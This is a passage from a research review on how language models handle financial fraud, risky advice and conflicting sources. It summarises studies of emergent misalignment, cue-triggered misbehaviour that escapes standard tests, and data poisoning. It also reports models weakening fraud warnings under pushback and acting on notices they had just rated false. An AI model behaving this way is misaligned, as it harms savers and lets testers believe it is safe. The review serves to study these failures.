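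*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for the risky financial advice dataset in an appendix. If the bad advice shared a cue that the ordinary examples lacked, the model misbehaved only when the cue was present. The paper's main finding, that clean data can activate bad examples that do little on their own, did not hold for this dataset.

In these cases, the model can pass the standard tests because it distinguishes good examples from bad ones very well and has learned when to behave badly. A financial assistant with this problem might give reckless answers only to prompts that resemble the bad advice. To catch it, a tester would have to guess which features of the bad advice the model uses as cues.

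### Which bad examples matter most

Some bad examples misalign a model more than others. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on Wang and colleagues' examples of wrong advice about careers, cars and education. They estimated how far each example pushed the model towards misaligned answers, then tested these estimates by removing examples and retraining the model.

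The model trained on wrong career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the 20% with the most estimated influence lowered it to about 40%, while removing the 20% with the least raised it to almost 55%. A model trained only on the less influential examples still became misaligned, but in the full dataset these examples diluted the effect of the more influential ones.

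An automatic rating of how harmful each answer was captured only part of this difference. The most influential examples also varied between models, so scores from one model worked less well on another. If the same is true of financial advice, the share of bad examples in a dataset only roughly predicts how much damage they will do.

### Weaker and less stable results

Other researchers have found emergent misalignment harder to produce. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code. They compared each model with a copy trained on secure code, which separates the effect of the insecure examples from that of fine-tuning itself. GPT-4o became misaligned, but only two of the open models did so consistently, and both had more than 200 billion parameters.

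Schreiber and Goldstein's result seems to conflict with the high rates of misalignment that Turner's team found in much smaller models. The training data probably explains most of the difference, because insecure code causes less misalignment than bad advice does. Schreiber and Goldstein's result is therefore not a good reason to expect small models to be safe after fine-tuning on risky financial advice.

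Their results on when to stop training may be more useful. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early avoided it while preserving at least 90% of the coding skill the model had gained. Early stopping also worked in 67% of cases with medical data, although it was harder to separate what the model had learned about medicine from its wider untruthfulness. Financial advice may be similar, since it also resembles many of the test questions.

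Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, and then on the risky answers again. About 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the misalignment, and the model stayed well behaved even after more risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. Answer length had produced a large part of the original result, although it is a poor guide to the quality of financial advice.

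### From an assistant's answers to web text

Fine-tuning experiments differ from pretraining on web pages because they train the assistant itself to give bad advice. On a scam page, the speaker is a promoter, and a model can learn to predict the promoter's words without making them more likely in the assistant's answers. The bad advice is also far more concentrated in 6,000 short answers on one subject than it would be in a pretraining collection.

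The experiments give some indirect evidence about pretraining. Wang and colleagues built their feature-finding tool from GPT-4o's pretraining text, and the toxic persona feature responds strongly to untrustworthy characters in such text. The researchers also produced emergent misalignment in a version of GPT-4o without safety training. These results suggest that the model learned to represent untrustworthy characters before any safety training. They do not show whether the model had a separate representation of fraudulent financial advisers, or how many scam pages it would need to form one.

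None of these experiments pretrained a model on known shares of expert and fraudulent financial text. Kaplan came closest by controlling the share of bad advice in medical mixtures, but also started with models already trained as assistants. A direct test would pretrain several copies of a model on collections that differed only in their financial documents, give every copy the same post-training, and then ask them ordinary questions about money.

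Such a test would have to vary the number of fraudulent documents as well as their share of the training data. Clarke and colleagues cite Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models with up to 13 billion parameters, regardless of the amount of clean text in the training data. A general view of investing is harder to learn than a response to a trigger, so the number of documents needed for financial fraud could be very different.

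The test would also need questions in several styles. If the model had learned to imitate the fraudulent adviser as one character among many, training on more scam text should mainly affect its answers to prompts that resemble scam pages. If the scam text had changed the assistant's own character, its answers to neutral questions should also get worse, perhaps even on subjects other than money.

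## Tests of finished models on investment fraud and false financial news

Researchers can test a finished assistant without access to its training data by describing an investment to it or showing it a news story, then recording its answer. The results seem to conflict. Assistants warn about fraudulent investments more consistently than lay people do, but they are little better than chance at judging whether someone has altered a paragraph of financial news.

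### Twelve investments and a determined investor

Early assistants sometimes fell for scams. In *Can LLMs be Scammed?*, Sehwag, Patel and colleagues (2024) wrote 37 scenarios based on a fraud classification from FINRA's investor education foundation. Each scenario put the model in the victim's place, such as deciding whether to buy concert tickets from a stranger online. Excluding unanswered questions, GPT-3.5 accepted 22% of the offers, GPT-4 9% and Llama 2 3%. The difference between GPT-4 and Llama 2 was only two scams. GPT-4's rate rose to 26% when the researchers rewrote the scenarios to make the seller more likable.

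Powdthavee tested seven later assistants as advisers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. An investor described one of twelve investments and asked whether it was legitimate, what the risks were and whether to go ahead. The investor then pushed back twice, for instance by claiming to have done more research. The investor sounded neutral in half of the 3,360 conversations and already keen to invest in the other half. GPT-4o rated the warnings in every reply from 0 to 5, where 5 meant the reply stated unambiguously that the offer was a fraud. For comparison, 1,201 American adults each played the adviser for one of the investments.

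| Investment | Models that endorsed it at first | People who endorsed it at first |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate, low risk | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Legitimate, high risk | 0.5% | 41.1% |
| Fraudulent | 0% | 13.3% (neutral investor), 14.1% (keen investor) |

The investor's enthusiasm did not weaken the models' first warnings about frauds, which averaged 4.64 for keen investors and 4.57 for neutral ones. Warnings were weaker in the hardest of the three bands of fraud, where no single detail reveals the scheme. One fund in that band had supposedly earned 12% a year for nine years, through the crises of 2008 and 2020, without a single loss. Gemini's warnings fell most in this band, and its warnings about the legitimate but risky investments averaged 1.93, compared with 3.60 for Claude.

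Models differed more once the investor pushed back. GPT-4o mini's warnings about frauds weakened by an average of 2.33 points, Llama 3.3 70B's by 0.79 and GPT-4o's by 0.52, while Claude's and Gemini's became slightly stronger. In one conversation about the nine-year fund, GPT-4o mini dropped its warning and offered a checklist for how to proceed. Models almost never endorsed an investment they had previously declined to endorse. In the last round, warnings grew stronger when the investor asked for a specific reason not to invest, and weaker when the investor appealed to strong feelings.

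Depending on the band and the opening, 16% to 26% of people withdrew their warnings about a fraud, compared with 0% to 8% of the models' replies. The human figures are based on people's ratings of their own answers, though. For keen investors, people reported withdrawing 16% to 17% of their warnings, but when GPT-4o scored their written answers, the range was 4% to 12%.

The people in this experiment were not professionals, though they knew more about money than most, since 78% of them got at least four out of five questions right on a financial quiz. Licensed advisers might have done much better in the experiment, so its results support comparing the models only with well-informed laypeople.

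The figure of 0% is also uncertain. Powdthavee had Claude rescore 250 of the models' replies, and Claude counted endorsements in 20% of them, while GPT-4o had counted 3.2%. Only 22 of the 250 replies concerned low-risk funds, so at least 28 of the 50 endorsements Claude counted were for risky or fraudulent investments. The two judges always agreed on whether a reply contained a warning. The evidence that the models warned about frauds is therefore stronger than the evidence that they never endorsed one.

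A larger problem is that all six fraud scenarios disclose that the seller is not registered with major regulators such as the SEC, while all three low-risk scenarios mention registration or regulation. A model could separate the two groups by that detail alone. A real promoter of a fraud would not volunteer that they were unregistered, and might well claim to have a license.

### Why caution about everything is not enough

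An assistant that rejected all twelve investments would have caught every fraud, but it would also have steered savers away from index funds, so it would not have told fraudulent investments from legitimate ones. Sehwag and colleagues' test contained only scams, so it would have given such an assistant a perfect score. The five categories in *Fraud-R1* (2025), a benchmark that tests models over several rounds of conversation, are also all kinds of fraud or phishing.

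Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the ability to distinguish from the general readiness to raise an alarm. It needs two numbers: the hit rate *H*, which is the share of frauds that set off an alarm, and the false-alarm rate *F*, which is the share of legitimate offers that do. A common measure of the ability to distinguish is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If an assistant raises alarms equally often for frauds and legitimate offers, *d′* is zero. If it only becomes more suspicious in general, both rates rise and *d′* stays roughly the same.

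The models in Powdthavee's experiment did distinguish in this sense, because they almost never warned against the low-risk funds. Their low endorsement rate for those funds partly reflects the scoring. Replies that told the investor to consult a professional or check the facts before going ahead did not count as endorsements. Many of the missing endorsements may therefore have been hedged approvals. Hedging is a milder fault than mistaking an index fund for a scam, but it still harms savers if it keeps their money in cash for years.

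*Beyond Detection* (2026) tested whether models would step in during live conversations, some with scammers and some legitimate. The last column below shows the formula's results for three of the five models, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Scams in which it intervened | False alarms in legitimate conversations | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 231 of 240 | 1 of 60 | 3.9 |
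| GPT-4.1-mini | 120 of 240 | 1 of 60 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 133 of 240 | 12 of 60 | 1.0 |

GPT-4o caught more scams than GPT-4.1-mini, but it was worse at telling them from legitimate conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest of the three, caught far more scams without more false alarms. With only 60 legitimate conversations, one more false alarm would change the top two values noticeably, but the order would probably stay the same.

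Some models mistake many ordinary messages for scams. Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, collected 2,742 real messages and asked nine models, most of them from 2024 or earlier, to label each one as scam, clean or uncertain. With a plain prompt, Llama 3 8B recognized 98.5% of the scams but only 1.9% of the clean messages. The reported figures imply that it labeled about 96% of all messages as scams. The best model, which the paper calls ChatGPT 4o1, recognized 92% of the scams and 58% of the clean messages.

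Adding a short list of common warning signs to the prompt greatly helped some models. With the list, Llama 3.1 8B recognized 42% of the clean messages, up from 3%, while its score on scams fell only from 96% to 92%. Apparently it could distinguish many of the messages but did not do so by default. A benchmark score therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and a saver who words a question differently may get a more or less cautious answer.

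False alarms also vary widely between models on the same data. In *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026), Gemini 2.0 mistook 351 of 1,426 harmless messages for scams and GPT-4o mistook 38. Two models that the researchers had fine-tuned on labeled scam data mistook four each. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), however, compared GPT-5 and several open models on 175,430 scam messages and a large collection of ordinary chats, and found the lowest precision in a model that its developers had fine-tuned specifically to detect fraud. Precision is the share of a model's scam verdicts that are correct.

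A model's false-alarm rate also depends on which harmless examples the test uses. Friendly chat looks much less like a scam than a bank's genuine payment reminder does, so a model that rarely flags chat may still flag the reminder. For investment advice, the most informative harmless examples would be lawful but enthusiastic sales pitches, but none of these tests contains many.

### Distrust that does not stop a payment

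Assistants can increasingly act for their users, for example by making payments, and an assistant may recognize a fraud but still make the payment. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote 196 false notices and paired each with a legitimate one from the same fictional organization. Of the false notices, 79 asked for payments or login details, and the rest gave wrong schedules, places or procedures. Each of five models rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7, then received a user's request to act on the notice, along with simulated tools for doing so.

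The models often acted on false notices that they had just rated 3 or lower. Gemini 3.6 Flash did so in 27% of such cases and Qwen3-14B in 99%. The other three were small open models from 2024, so these rates may be too high for current assistants. But Gemini 3.6 Flash is recent, and it acted on 48% of all the false notices when it wasn't asked to rate them first, and on 29% when it was. A test that first asks whether a notice is credible can therefore make an assistant look safer than it will be in use.

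Kanaan and colleagues also tried a simple warning about misinformation. It cut Gemini's harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but it also cut its correct actions on legitimate notices from 89% to 48%. If a refusal to act counts as an alarm, *d′* fell from about 1.8 to 1.4. By this measure, the warning made Gemini less willing to act but no more selective, even though its credibility ratings separated true from false notices better than before. By the same calculation, *d′* also fell for Llama 3.1 8B and both Gemma 2 models, although some of their rates are so close to 100% that rounding affects the result.

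### Altered paragraphs of financial news

False news about a real company is harder for an assistant to judge than a promise of 40% a year, which it can reject from general knowledge. *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces RFC-BENCH, a benchmark built from news about US-listed companies that Yahoo Finance carried between April and December 2025. It has 1,826 pairs of paragraphs, each made up of an original and a version altered by GPT-4.1. The model changed a number, reversed the direction of a movement or opinion, exaggerated the tone, or substituted a different cause. Financial experts then checked the results.

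In the main test, models read one paragraph at a time and labeled it true or false. Random guessing would score 50%. The best of 14 models, DeepSeek-reasoner, scored 53.6%, and GPT-5.2 scored 45.7%. Adding a few labeled examples to the prompt helped slightly. The best score with examples is 56.7% in the paper's introduction but 58.4% in its results section. All of these scores exclude answers in the wrong format, which some open models gave hundreds of times.

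In a second test, models read both paragraphs, and most scored between 85% and 97%. The improvement from near-chance scores can't be credited to the reference text alone, because the question also changed. Models now had to identify which of the four kinds of alteration GPT-4.1 had made, rather than decide whether a paragraph was false, and a reader can spot a changed number, for example, without knowing anything about finance.

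*Fact4ac at the Financial Misinformation Detection Challenge Task* (Hoang and Nguyen, 2026) gives an example of why the single-paragraph test is so hard. In the original paragraph, shares in the hotel company Hilton rose 11.2% after its last earnings report, and in the altered version they rose 0.6%. Both numbers are ordinary, so nobody could choose between them without looking up the share price. Financial skill would not help a model that finished training before the news came out. The best answer would be "I can't tell", which the test did not allow.

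The low scores therefore reflect missing information at least as much as poor judgment. But some mistakes suggest poor judgment. Models tended to reject forecasts, such as a report projecting a fall of nearly 30% in Tesla's earnings, and to accept false stories written like news agency reports, such as one with invented figures for McDonald's. They seem to have relied on journalistic style, much as models in the biography experiments favored newspaper-like text.

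### A fine-tuned model that scores 96%

Hoang and Nguyen seem to overturn this result. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on labeled paragraphs and won a competition based on RFC-BENCH, scoring 95.4% on the public test and 96.3% on the private one. The competition was not noticeably easier than the original benchmark. GPT-4.1 with two examples scored 55% and 57% on the same tests, and the Qwen models scored between 49% and 56% before fine-tuning.

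In Hoang and Nguyen's own development test, even a model with half a billion parameters reached 96%. Such a small model contains little financial knowledge, and no model can determine from the text how much Hilton's shares rose, so the fine-tuned models must have relied on some other clue.

One possible explanation is the rewriting itself. GPT-4.1 produced all the false paragraphs, while the true ones came from published news, so a model could score well by learning to recognize GPT-4.1's phrasing. Jiang and colleagues checked whether features such as length and punctuation could explain good results, but only for the test that gives models both paragraphs.

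The other possible explanation is overlap between the training and test data. For their development test, Hoang and Nguyen split the paragraphs at random, with 70% for training. If the split ignored the pairs, around 70% of the test paragraphs had a partner in the training data, always with the opposite label. A model that remembered the partner could give the right answer without judging the content. The errors fit this explanation because they were concentrated in stories with neither version in the training data. Hoang and Nguyen reject memorization and attribute these errors to a lack of linguistic clues.

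Overlap alone probably does not explain the 96% score, because a model that used every partner perfectly and guessed the rest would score about 85%. This estimate is rough, since some articles may have supplied more than one pair, but it suggests that traces of the rewriting also contributed. The same overlap would affect the official tests if the organizers put partners on both sides of the split.

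Results from a second fine-tuned model are another reason for doubt. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MFMDQwen*, trained Qwen3-8B on several collections of true and false financial claims, and it scored 95.4% on RFC-BENCH paragraphs. Another of the collections tests whether claims agree with passages from company reports, which is closer to what a careful analyst does. The fine-tuned model scored 70% on that test, below the 75% that Qwen3-8B scored without the extra training, even though the training included examples of this task.

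Researchers could settle much of this by having GPT-4.1 rephrase true paragraphs without changing any facts and then running the detector on them. A detector that relied on signs of machine rewriting would label these paragraphs false. Keeping all versions of a story on the same side of the division would remove the overlap. Until somebody runs such tests, the 96% result is not good evidence that a model can recognize false financial news without looking anything up.

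### Known patterns and unknown facts

Models can do well on fraud and poorly on news because the two tasks require different knowledge. Rejecting a fund advertised as earning 40% a year without risk takes general facts about investing, which thousands of documents repeat. A model can reject the wrong figure for Hilton only if it knows one particular fact, which may not have existed when training ended.

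*AdversaRiskQA* (Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions that open with a confident false statement about textbook finance, such as that cash is the least liquid asset. All six corrected that statement. GPT-5 corrected 96% of the basic false statements about finance and 82% of the advanced ones.

Some of the failures are weak evidence of what the models had learned. None of the six models corrected a false statement about how to measure a company's solvency, but the question that followed was about a different ratio, so they could answer it without using the false statement. The test still counted these answers as wrong because a user might be left believing the statement.

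Real misinformation is often easier to spot than the paragraphs in RFC-BENCH. Kanaan and colleagues had three models rate credible news and fact-checked false claims, all from September 2024 or later. On financial topics, the models rated the credible news about two points higher on the seven-point scale. The news and the claims also differed in format and source, so the ratings may partly reflect how the texts were written.

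Investment fraud usually combines both kinds of falsehood. A promoter may promise an impossible return, which a model can reject from general knowledge, and also claim a license, which the model can check only in a regulator's register. A careful fraudster could promise a plausible 9% a year and invent the license, leaving little for the model to recognize as false. Powdthavee's hardest band comes closest to this case, but its descriptions still include the fact that the main regulators had not registered the firm.

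An assistant with web search could look up the license, but only if it searches. When Ross and Lo had their model build portfolios, it used search for none of the clients when search was available, 0.7% when it was encouraged, and 99.9% when it was required. A model might search more often when asked to judge a suspicious offer, but it would be unwise to assume so. It would also have to decide which results to believe.

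### Whether the advice fits the client

Ross and Lo found that models relied heavily on clients' stated risk tolerance. They point out that an adviser must consider both a client's willingness to take risks and the capacity to bear losses, which depends on income, debts and how soon the client needs the money. A retired person with large debts may describe himself as an aggressive investor but be unable to afford a fall in the market.

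Stated risk tolerance accounted for 88% of the predictive weight for GPT-4o's allocation to stocks, but 55% for GPT-5.4's. Web search led GPT-4o to draw on more of the client's profile when deciding how much to keep in cash, but to rely on fewer facts when deciding how much to put into stocks.

Relying heavily on one fact can be reasonable. Whether a client was saving for education carried 84% of the weight in GPT-4o's use of tax-advantaged accounts, which seems sensible because that category included a college savings plan. Ross and Lo also cite a 2025 study by Christian Fieberg and colleagues that found the same dependence on risk tolerance in a wider range of models and considered it broadly appropriate. Ross and Lo respond that people don't report their risk tolerance reliably and overstate it when markets have been rising. If so, an assistant that takes the client's word will recommend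 the most stocks when clients are overconfident.

Powdthavee's experiment could not measure how well the advice suited the investors, because they gave almost no information about themselves. Endorsing an index fund counted as correct even if the investor would need the money next month.

### Pretraining, post-training and instructions

Powdthavee suggests that the models may have spotted fraud better than people did because of safety training, patterns learned in pretraining, or freedom from the social pressure that makes people soften bad news. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

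The instructions a company gives a model when deploying it can also affect the model's warnings. Powdthavee repeated the first round of the fraud conversations with four models and different instructions. Telling a model to be encouraging and match the user's enthusiasm weakened its warnings by 0.44 points on average, although every reply still contained a warning. A bank and a trading app could therefore offer the same model but give their customers warnings of different strength.

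Topcuoglu and colleagues attribute some of a model's ability to detect scams to pretraining. Their evidence is that Llama 3.1 70B classified 61% of their own messages correctly and 60% of nearly 60,000 new ones, while BERT, a 2018 model they had fine-tuned on scam messages, fell from 59% on their own messages to 39% on the new ones. But Llama is far larger than BERT and has a different design, so the comparison does not show how much pretraining contributed.

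None of these studies compares a pretrained model with the assistant its developer made from it, which would be a direct test. In Hoang and Nguyen's results, the label "pretrained" means only that they had not yet fine-tuned the model on financial news. The models with that label had already been post-trained as assistants.

A pretrained model continues text and may not answer a plain question. Researchers could instead show the pretrained model and the post-trained assistant several investment descriptions labeled "fraudulent" or "legitimate", add a new description, and compare the probabilities they give to the two labels. If the models did equally well, pretraining probably supplied the ability to recognize fraud, and post-training mainly taught the assistant to warn people without being asked. If the pretrained model did much worse, post-training added more than the habit of warning people.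 Running the same test on versions saved during pretraining could also show when the ability appeared.

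## Tests of how models weigh sources shown to them

An assistant that searches the web for information about a trading platform may find a regulator's notice and a promoter's page that contradict each other. Researchers can recreate this by putting conflicting documents in a prompt and recording which one the model's answer follows. If the documents describe invented people or companies, the model can't answer from facts about them learned in training. If the answer then changes when researchers change only the names of the sources, the model must have learned something in training about sources of that kind.

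These tests are good evidence of how an assistant will treat search results, but weak evidence of whether it learned selectively from its training data. A model could follow the official document in a prompt because it has read many remarks that official statistics are more reliable than forum gossip. It could still have learned the gossip's claims during pretraining, much as Slocum and colleagues' model learned claims from documents that it could recognize as false. The preference for official documents could also come from post-training.

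### Agreement with fact-checkers

An early test of what models had learned did not show them any documents. In *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models*, Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues (2023) proposed measuring how often a model agrees with trusted publishers about disputed claims. They collected 20,871 claims that certified fact-checkers had reviewed, such as an Indian rumor that scribbling on bank notes makes them invalid. For the claims with a clear verdict, they gave the model the date and country and asked whether the claim was true.

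Fact-checkers mostly review falsehoods, so a model that always answered "no" would have been right 88% of the time. The researchers therefore averaged each model's accuracy on true claims and its accuracy on false claims, so a model that always answered "no" would score 50%. The smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 scored 51%, because it rejected nearly every claim. A larger version scored 72% and the largest scored 80%.

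The larger models' answers matched fact-checkers' verdicts more often, but this doesn't show that the models had learned to treat fact-checkers as reliable. A model might have been trained on the fact-check itself, or on enough other text about bank notes to reject the rumor without it. Adding search results to the prompt raised the middle model's score only from 71% to 74%.

### Invented sources with equally plausible claims

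Schuster and colleagues isolated the effect of the source more carefully. They took descriptions of fictional people, buildings, products and other things, and changed one detail in each, such as a budget or a profession, to make 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions. They presented these as tables so that writing style could not influence the result. They first measured the probability a model gave to each version without a source, then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how much the probability changed. Each pair appeared in both orders, since models often favor an option because of its position.

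All 13 models preferred a claim with a source to one marked "No source available". Eleven ranked governments and newspapers above named individuals and social media users. This ranking would usually help a saver, but the models also tended to prefer newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. In the study of financial influencers that IOSCO cites, unskilled influencers had more followers than skilled ones, so preferring accounts with more followers would lead a model towards worse advice.

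A model's answer about which source is more credible imperfectly predicts its behavior. In 139 of 195 comparisons, asking directly about credibility produced a stronger preference for the source the model already favored in its behavior, but in 38 it produced a preference for the other source. Most models also chose a side when the prompt gave them little basis for a choice and they could have answered that the question was impossible to settle.

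Schuster and colleagues suggest that models pick up human judgments of credibility from their training text. That is the most natural explanation for a ranking that appears in four model families, but the experiment did not vary the training text, so it cannot confirm this.

### Repetition overturns the ranking

Schuster and colleagues gave models one government table and a conflicting claim from social media, which they presented in several ways. The models' preference for official sources did not hold when the social media claim was repeated.

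| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift in preference |
|---|---|
| Two tables, each from a different user | 34 points |
| One table, attributed to both users | 6 points |
| The same user's table, printed twice | 30 points |

Printing one user's table twice made every model prefer it to the government's. Naming a second user above a single copy of the table had little effect, so the models responded mainly to repeated text rather than to the number of people making a claim. A promoter could exploit this by publishing the same announcement on several sites, if an assistant retrieves more than one copy.

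An instruction to consider the sources and disregard simple repetition weakened the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B, a small model, to give the same answers when a table was repeated as it had originally given without the repetition. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training cut the effect by 78% when a government source was compared with social media, and by 79% when it was compared with a claim that had no source. In the second comparison, the model kept about 73% of its original preference for the government source.

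The training examples used newspapers and individuals as sources, so the model also improved on kinds of source that were not in those examples. But the copies were identical, and Schuster and colleagues note that deleting duplicates would have solved the problem in their simple setting. Promoters can reword their copies, which makes them harder to delete and might also make the fine-tuning less effective.

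### Documents, users and a model's own knowledge

When the subject is real, a model can also use what it already knows, and the user may have an opinion. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and school mathematics. Some prompts also included an answer the user believed, an answer stated in a document, or both, and each of these answers could be right or wrong.

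Documents influenced the answers more than users did in 39 of 54 combinations of model and dataset. The study also compares pretrained models with the assistants that developers made from them, which few studies do. In the Llama models, the average ratio of user influence to document influence fell from 1.19 before post-training to 0.85 afterwards. In the Qwen3 family, it fell from 0.95 to 0.84. An assistant that relies less on its user is harder for an eager investor to persuade, but whoever writes the pages it retrieves has more influence over its answers.

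Most of the models were poor at separating good information from bad. When a model had the wrong answer and a user or document supplied the right one, it adopted the right one 78% to 90% of the time on average, depending on the dataset and the source. When a model had the right answer and the prompt asserted a wrong one, it kept its own only 31% to 41% of the time. Li and colleagues also found that the difference in how models treated users and documents nearly vanished when the assertion was tailored to the question instead of just stating an answer.

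After fine-tuning on a mixture of right, wrong and conflicting assertions, Qwen3-8B kept its right answers 67% of the time, up from 18%, but it accepted corrections only 65% of the time, down from 92%. Part of the gain therefore came from the model changing its answers less often, whether they were right or wrong. When the user and the document disagreed, accuracy rose from 60% to 74%, but a version fine-tuned on the same kinds of question without assertions showed about half of that gain.

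Knowledge of related facts seems to protect a model from misleading context. In *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters answered 995 questions correctly in all 30 attempts, but got only 34% right after the researchers added misleading context. They also ranked facts by how well the model knew related ones. With a single piece of misleading context from simulated peers, accuracy fell by 18 points for the facts with the best supporting knowledge and by 29 points for those with the worst. More authoritative sources lowered accuracy further, particularly for facts with little supporting knowledge. A model is likely to have little supporting knowledge about a newly launched platform.

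### Unreliable text in answers and summaries

Unlike these experiments, *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) warned models in the prompt to ignore untrustworthy sources. GPT-4o wrote the test documents, which described fictional government agencies, crimes and natural disasters in the style of sources ranging from the Encyclopedia Britannica to Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, fan fiction and unattributed conspiratorial text. Each document carried a web address, except that the unattributed text had none that a reader could trust. The prompts also contained irrelevant web pages, as search results often do.

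The test has three parts. In the first, the model sees only an unreliable document that answers a factual question, and it should say it doesn't know. In the second, it also sees a reliable document that gives a slightly different answer, which it should follow. In the third, it writes a summary from a reliable and an unreliable document and should leave out facts that only the unreliable one contains. The table shows how often three models failed when the unreliable document was conspiratorial text.

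| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer from the unreliable text alone | 99.3% | 46.7% | 100% |
| Follow Britannica when the two conflict | 11.2% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| Keep the unreliable text out of a summary | 20.5% | 8.0% | 42.2% |

The models, particularly those that reason before answering, such as o3, could usually choose the better of two conflicting documents. They did much worse when no better document contradicted the bad one. This is common with new investment schemes, since the only detailed description may be the scheme's own website.

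The summaries were worse when Reddit was the unreliable source. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 included facts from Reddit in 57% to 87% of cases, depending on the model and the reliable source. Some of these failures are debatable, because forum posts are often accurate and Ahdritz and Kleiman class Reddit as potentially trustworthy. The scoring also counted any summary that contained the unreliable fact as a failure, apparently even if the summary warned readers about its source.

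To check that the artificial documents had not distorted the results, the researchers paired 413 real Reuters articles with articles on the same events from websites that PolitiFact or Wikipedia had marked as unreliable. They gave the two articles in each pair contradictory versions of an added detail, such as the color of somebody's shirt. Llama 3.3 70B failed to give the Reuters version 43% of the time, GPT-4o 29% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 24%. But Gemini seldom gave the wrong detail. It answered "I don't know" in 22% of cases, which counted as failure but would leave a saver much better off than a promoter's figure would.

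All of the models could identify the better sources when asked. Gemini sometimes noted in its reasoning that some fan fiction was not a factual source, then in its summary named a grant program that appeared only in the fan fiction. Kanaan and colleagues similarly found models that acted on notices they had just rated as not credible.

Ahdritz and Kleiman trace the problem to pretraining without source labels, which leaves models to rely mainly on superficial style. Models also rarely train on several documents about the same subject side by side, so they get little practice comparing accounts. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest adding web addresses to pretraining documents, a method called metadata conditioning.

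These models could tell a good source from a bad one, which makes this explanation less plausible for them. They had difficulty using that judgment while writing, and reasoning reduced the difficulty in most tests without any change to the pretraining documents. Ahdritz and Kleiman also name a limited ability to screen out distractions as a main bottleneck, which fits their results better. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current assistants may be considerably better at this.

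### Newer pages and confident forecasts

Cues that have little to do with who wrote a document can also mislead a model. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) asked seven small open models to predict whether a risk score would be high or low. Each prompt contained a series of numbers and a written summary that supported opposite predictions. In one test, the correct evidence was more recent. In another, the prompt showed that the wrong evidence was unreliable, either with a note that the observations were incomplete or corrupted or by leaving out half of the numbers.

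Most models followed newer evidence more consistently than they followed more reliable evidence. Newer evidence was always right in this experiment, but on the web a promoter can post a new page every day while a regulator's warning gets older.

The models did worst when the prompt included a wrong forecast from an external tool. When the forecast came after the evidence, the Qwen3 and Gemma models followed it almost every time in many of the tests. The prompt gave them some reason to trust the forecast, since it said that the tool had analyzed the same observations. Still, the result suggests that a price prediction on a promoter's page could outweigh the actual price history beside it. Changes in framing, such as presenting the task as a financial one, generally mattered less than the order of the evidence.

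### Trust labels and warnings about conflict

If models prefer better sources but do so inconsistently, a developer could judge the sources for them. Ruotong Pan and colleagues proposed a way to do this, *credibility-aware generation*, in 2024. According to Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, the system labels each retrieved document as high or low in credibility, based on its source's reputation, and includes the labels in the prompt. Pan's team also trained models to use the labels when writing answers. Hwang and colleagues object that many sources have no reputation to go by and that reputation is not the same as accuracy. Both objections apply to a new scam site, although a cautious system could label every unknown site as low in credibility.

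Asking the model to rate the documents has achieved little so far. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) breaks an answer into separate claims and checks each one against every retrieved document. If some documents support a claim and others contradict it, the system reports the conflict to the model and prompts it for a new answer. On TruthfulQA, this raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b from 82.60% to 85.03%. When the model also rated the trustworthiness of the documents, accuracy rose to 85.19%, or one or two more correct answers out of about 800 questions.

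That small gain is a poor guide to finance, since TruthfulQA covers popular misconceptions, and search results on those may already be fairly good. But Liu and colleagues describe an error that could easily happen with scams. A model had correctly answered that chewing gum is legal in Singapore and only its sale and import are banned. After it was shown the conflict, it switched to the wrong answer because several authoritative-looking documents gave that answer.

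Warning a model that its sources conflict may help more if the warning includes the cause. Sources can disagree because one is false, because one is out of date, or because the matter is open to debate, and an assistant should respond differently to each type of conflict. Khatri (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, cites a 2025 study in which telling a model the type of conflict improved its responses by about 24 points. But the type is hard to identify. The 11 fast classifiers Khatri tested were right 50% to 67% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 61% of the time.

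### Cross-checking and weighted votes

RA-RAG, a system by Hwang and colleagues, estimates a source's reliability from how often it agrees with other sources, without using its reputation or asking the model for its opinion. A model first answers a set of checking questions several times, each time using documents from only one source. For each question, the system then chooses an answer by weighted vote, with all sources starting at equal weight. A source's estimated reliability is the share of its answers that match the chosen ones, leaving out questions on which it has no information. The system gives more weight to the sources that matched more often and repeats the vote until the weights settle.

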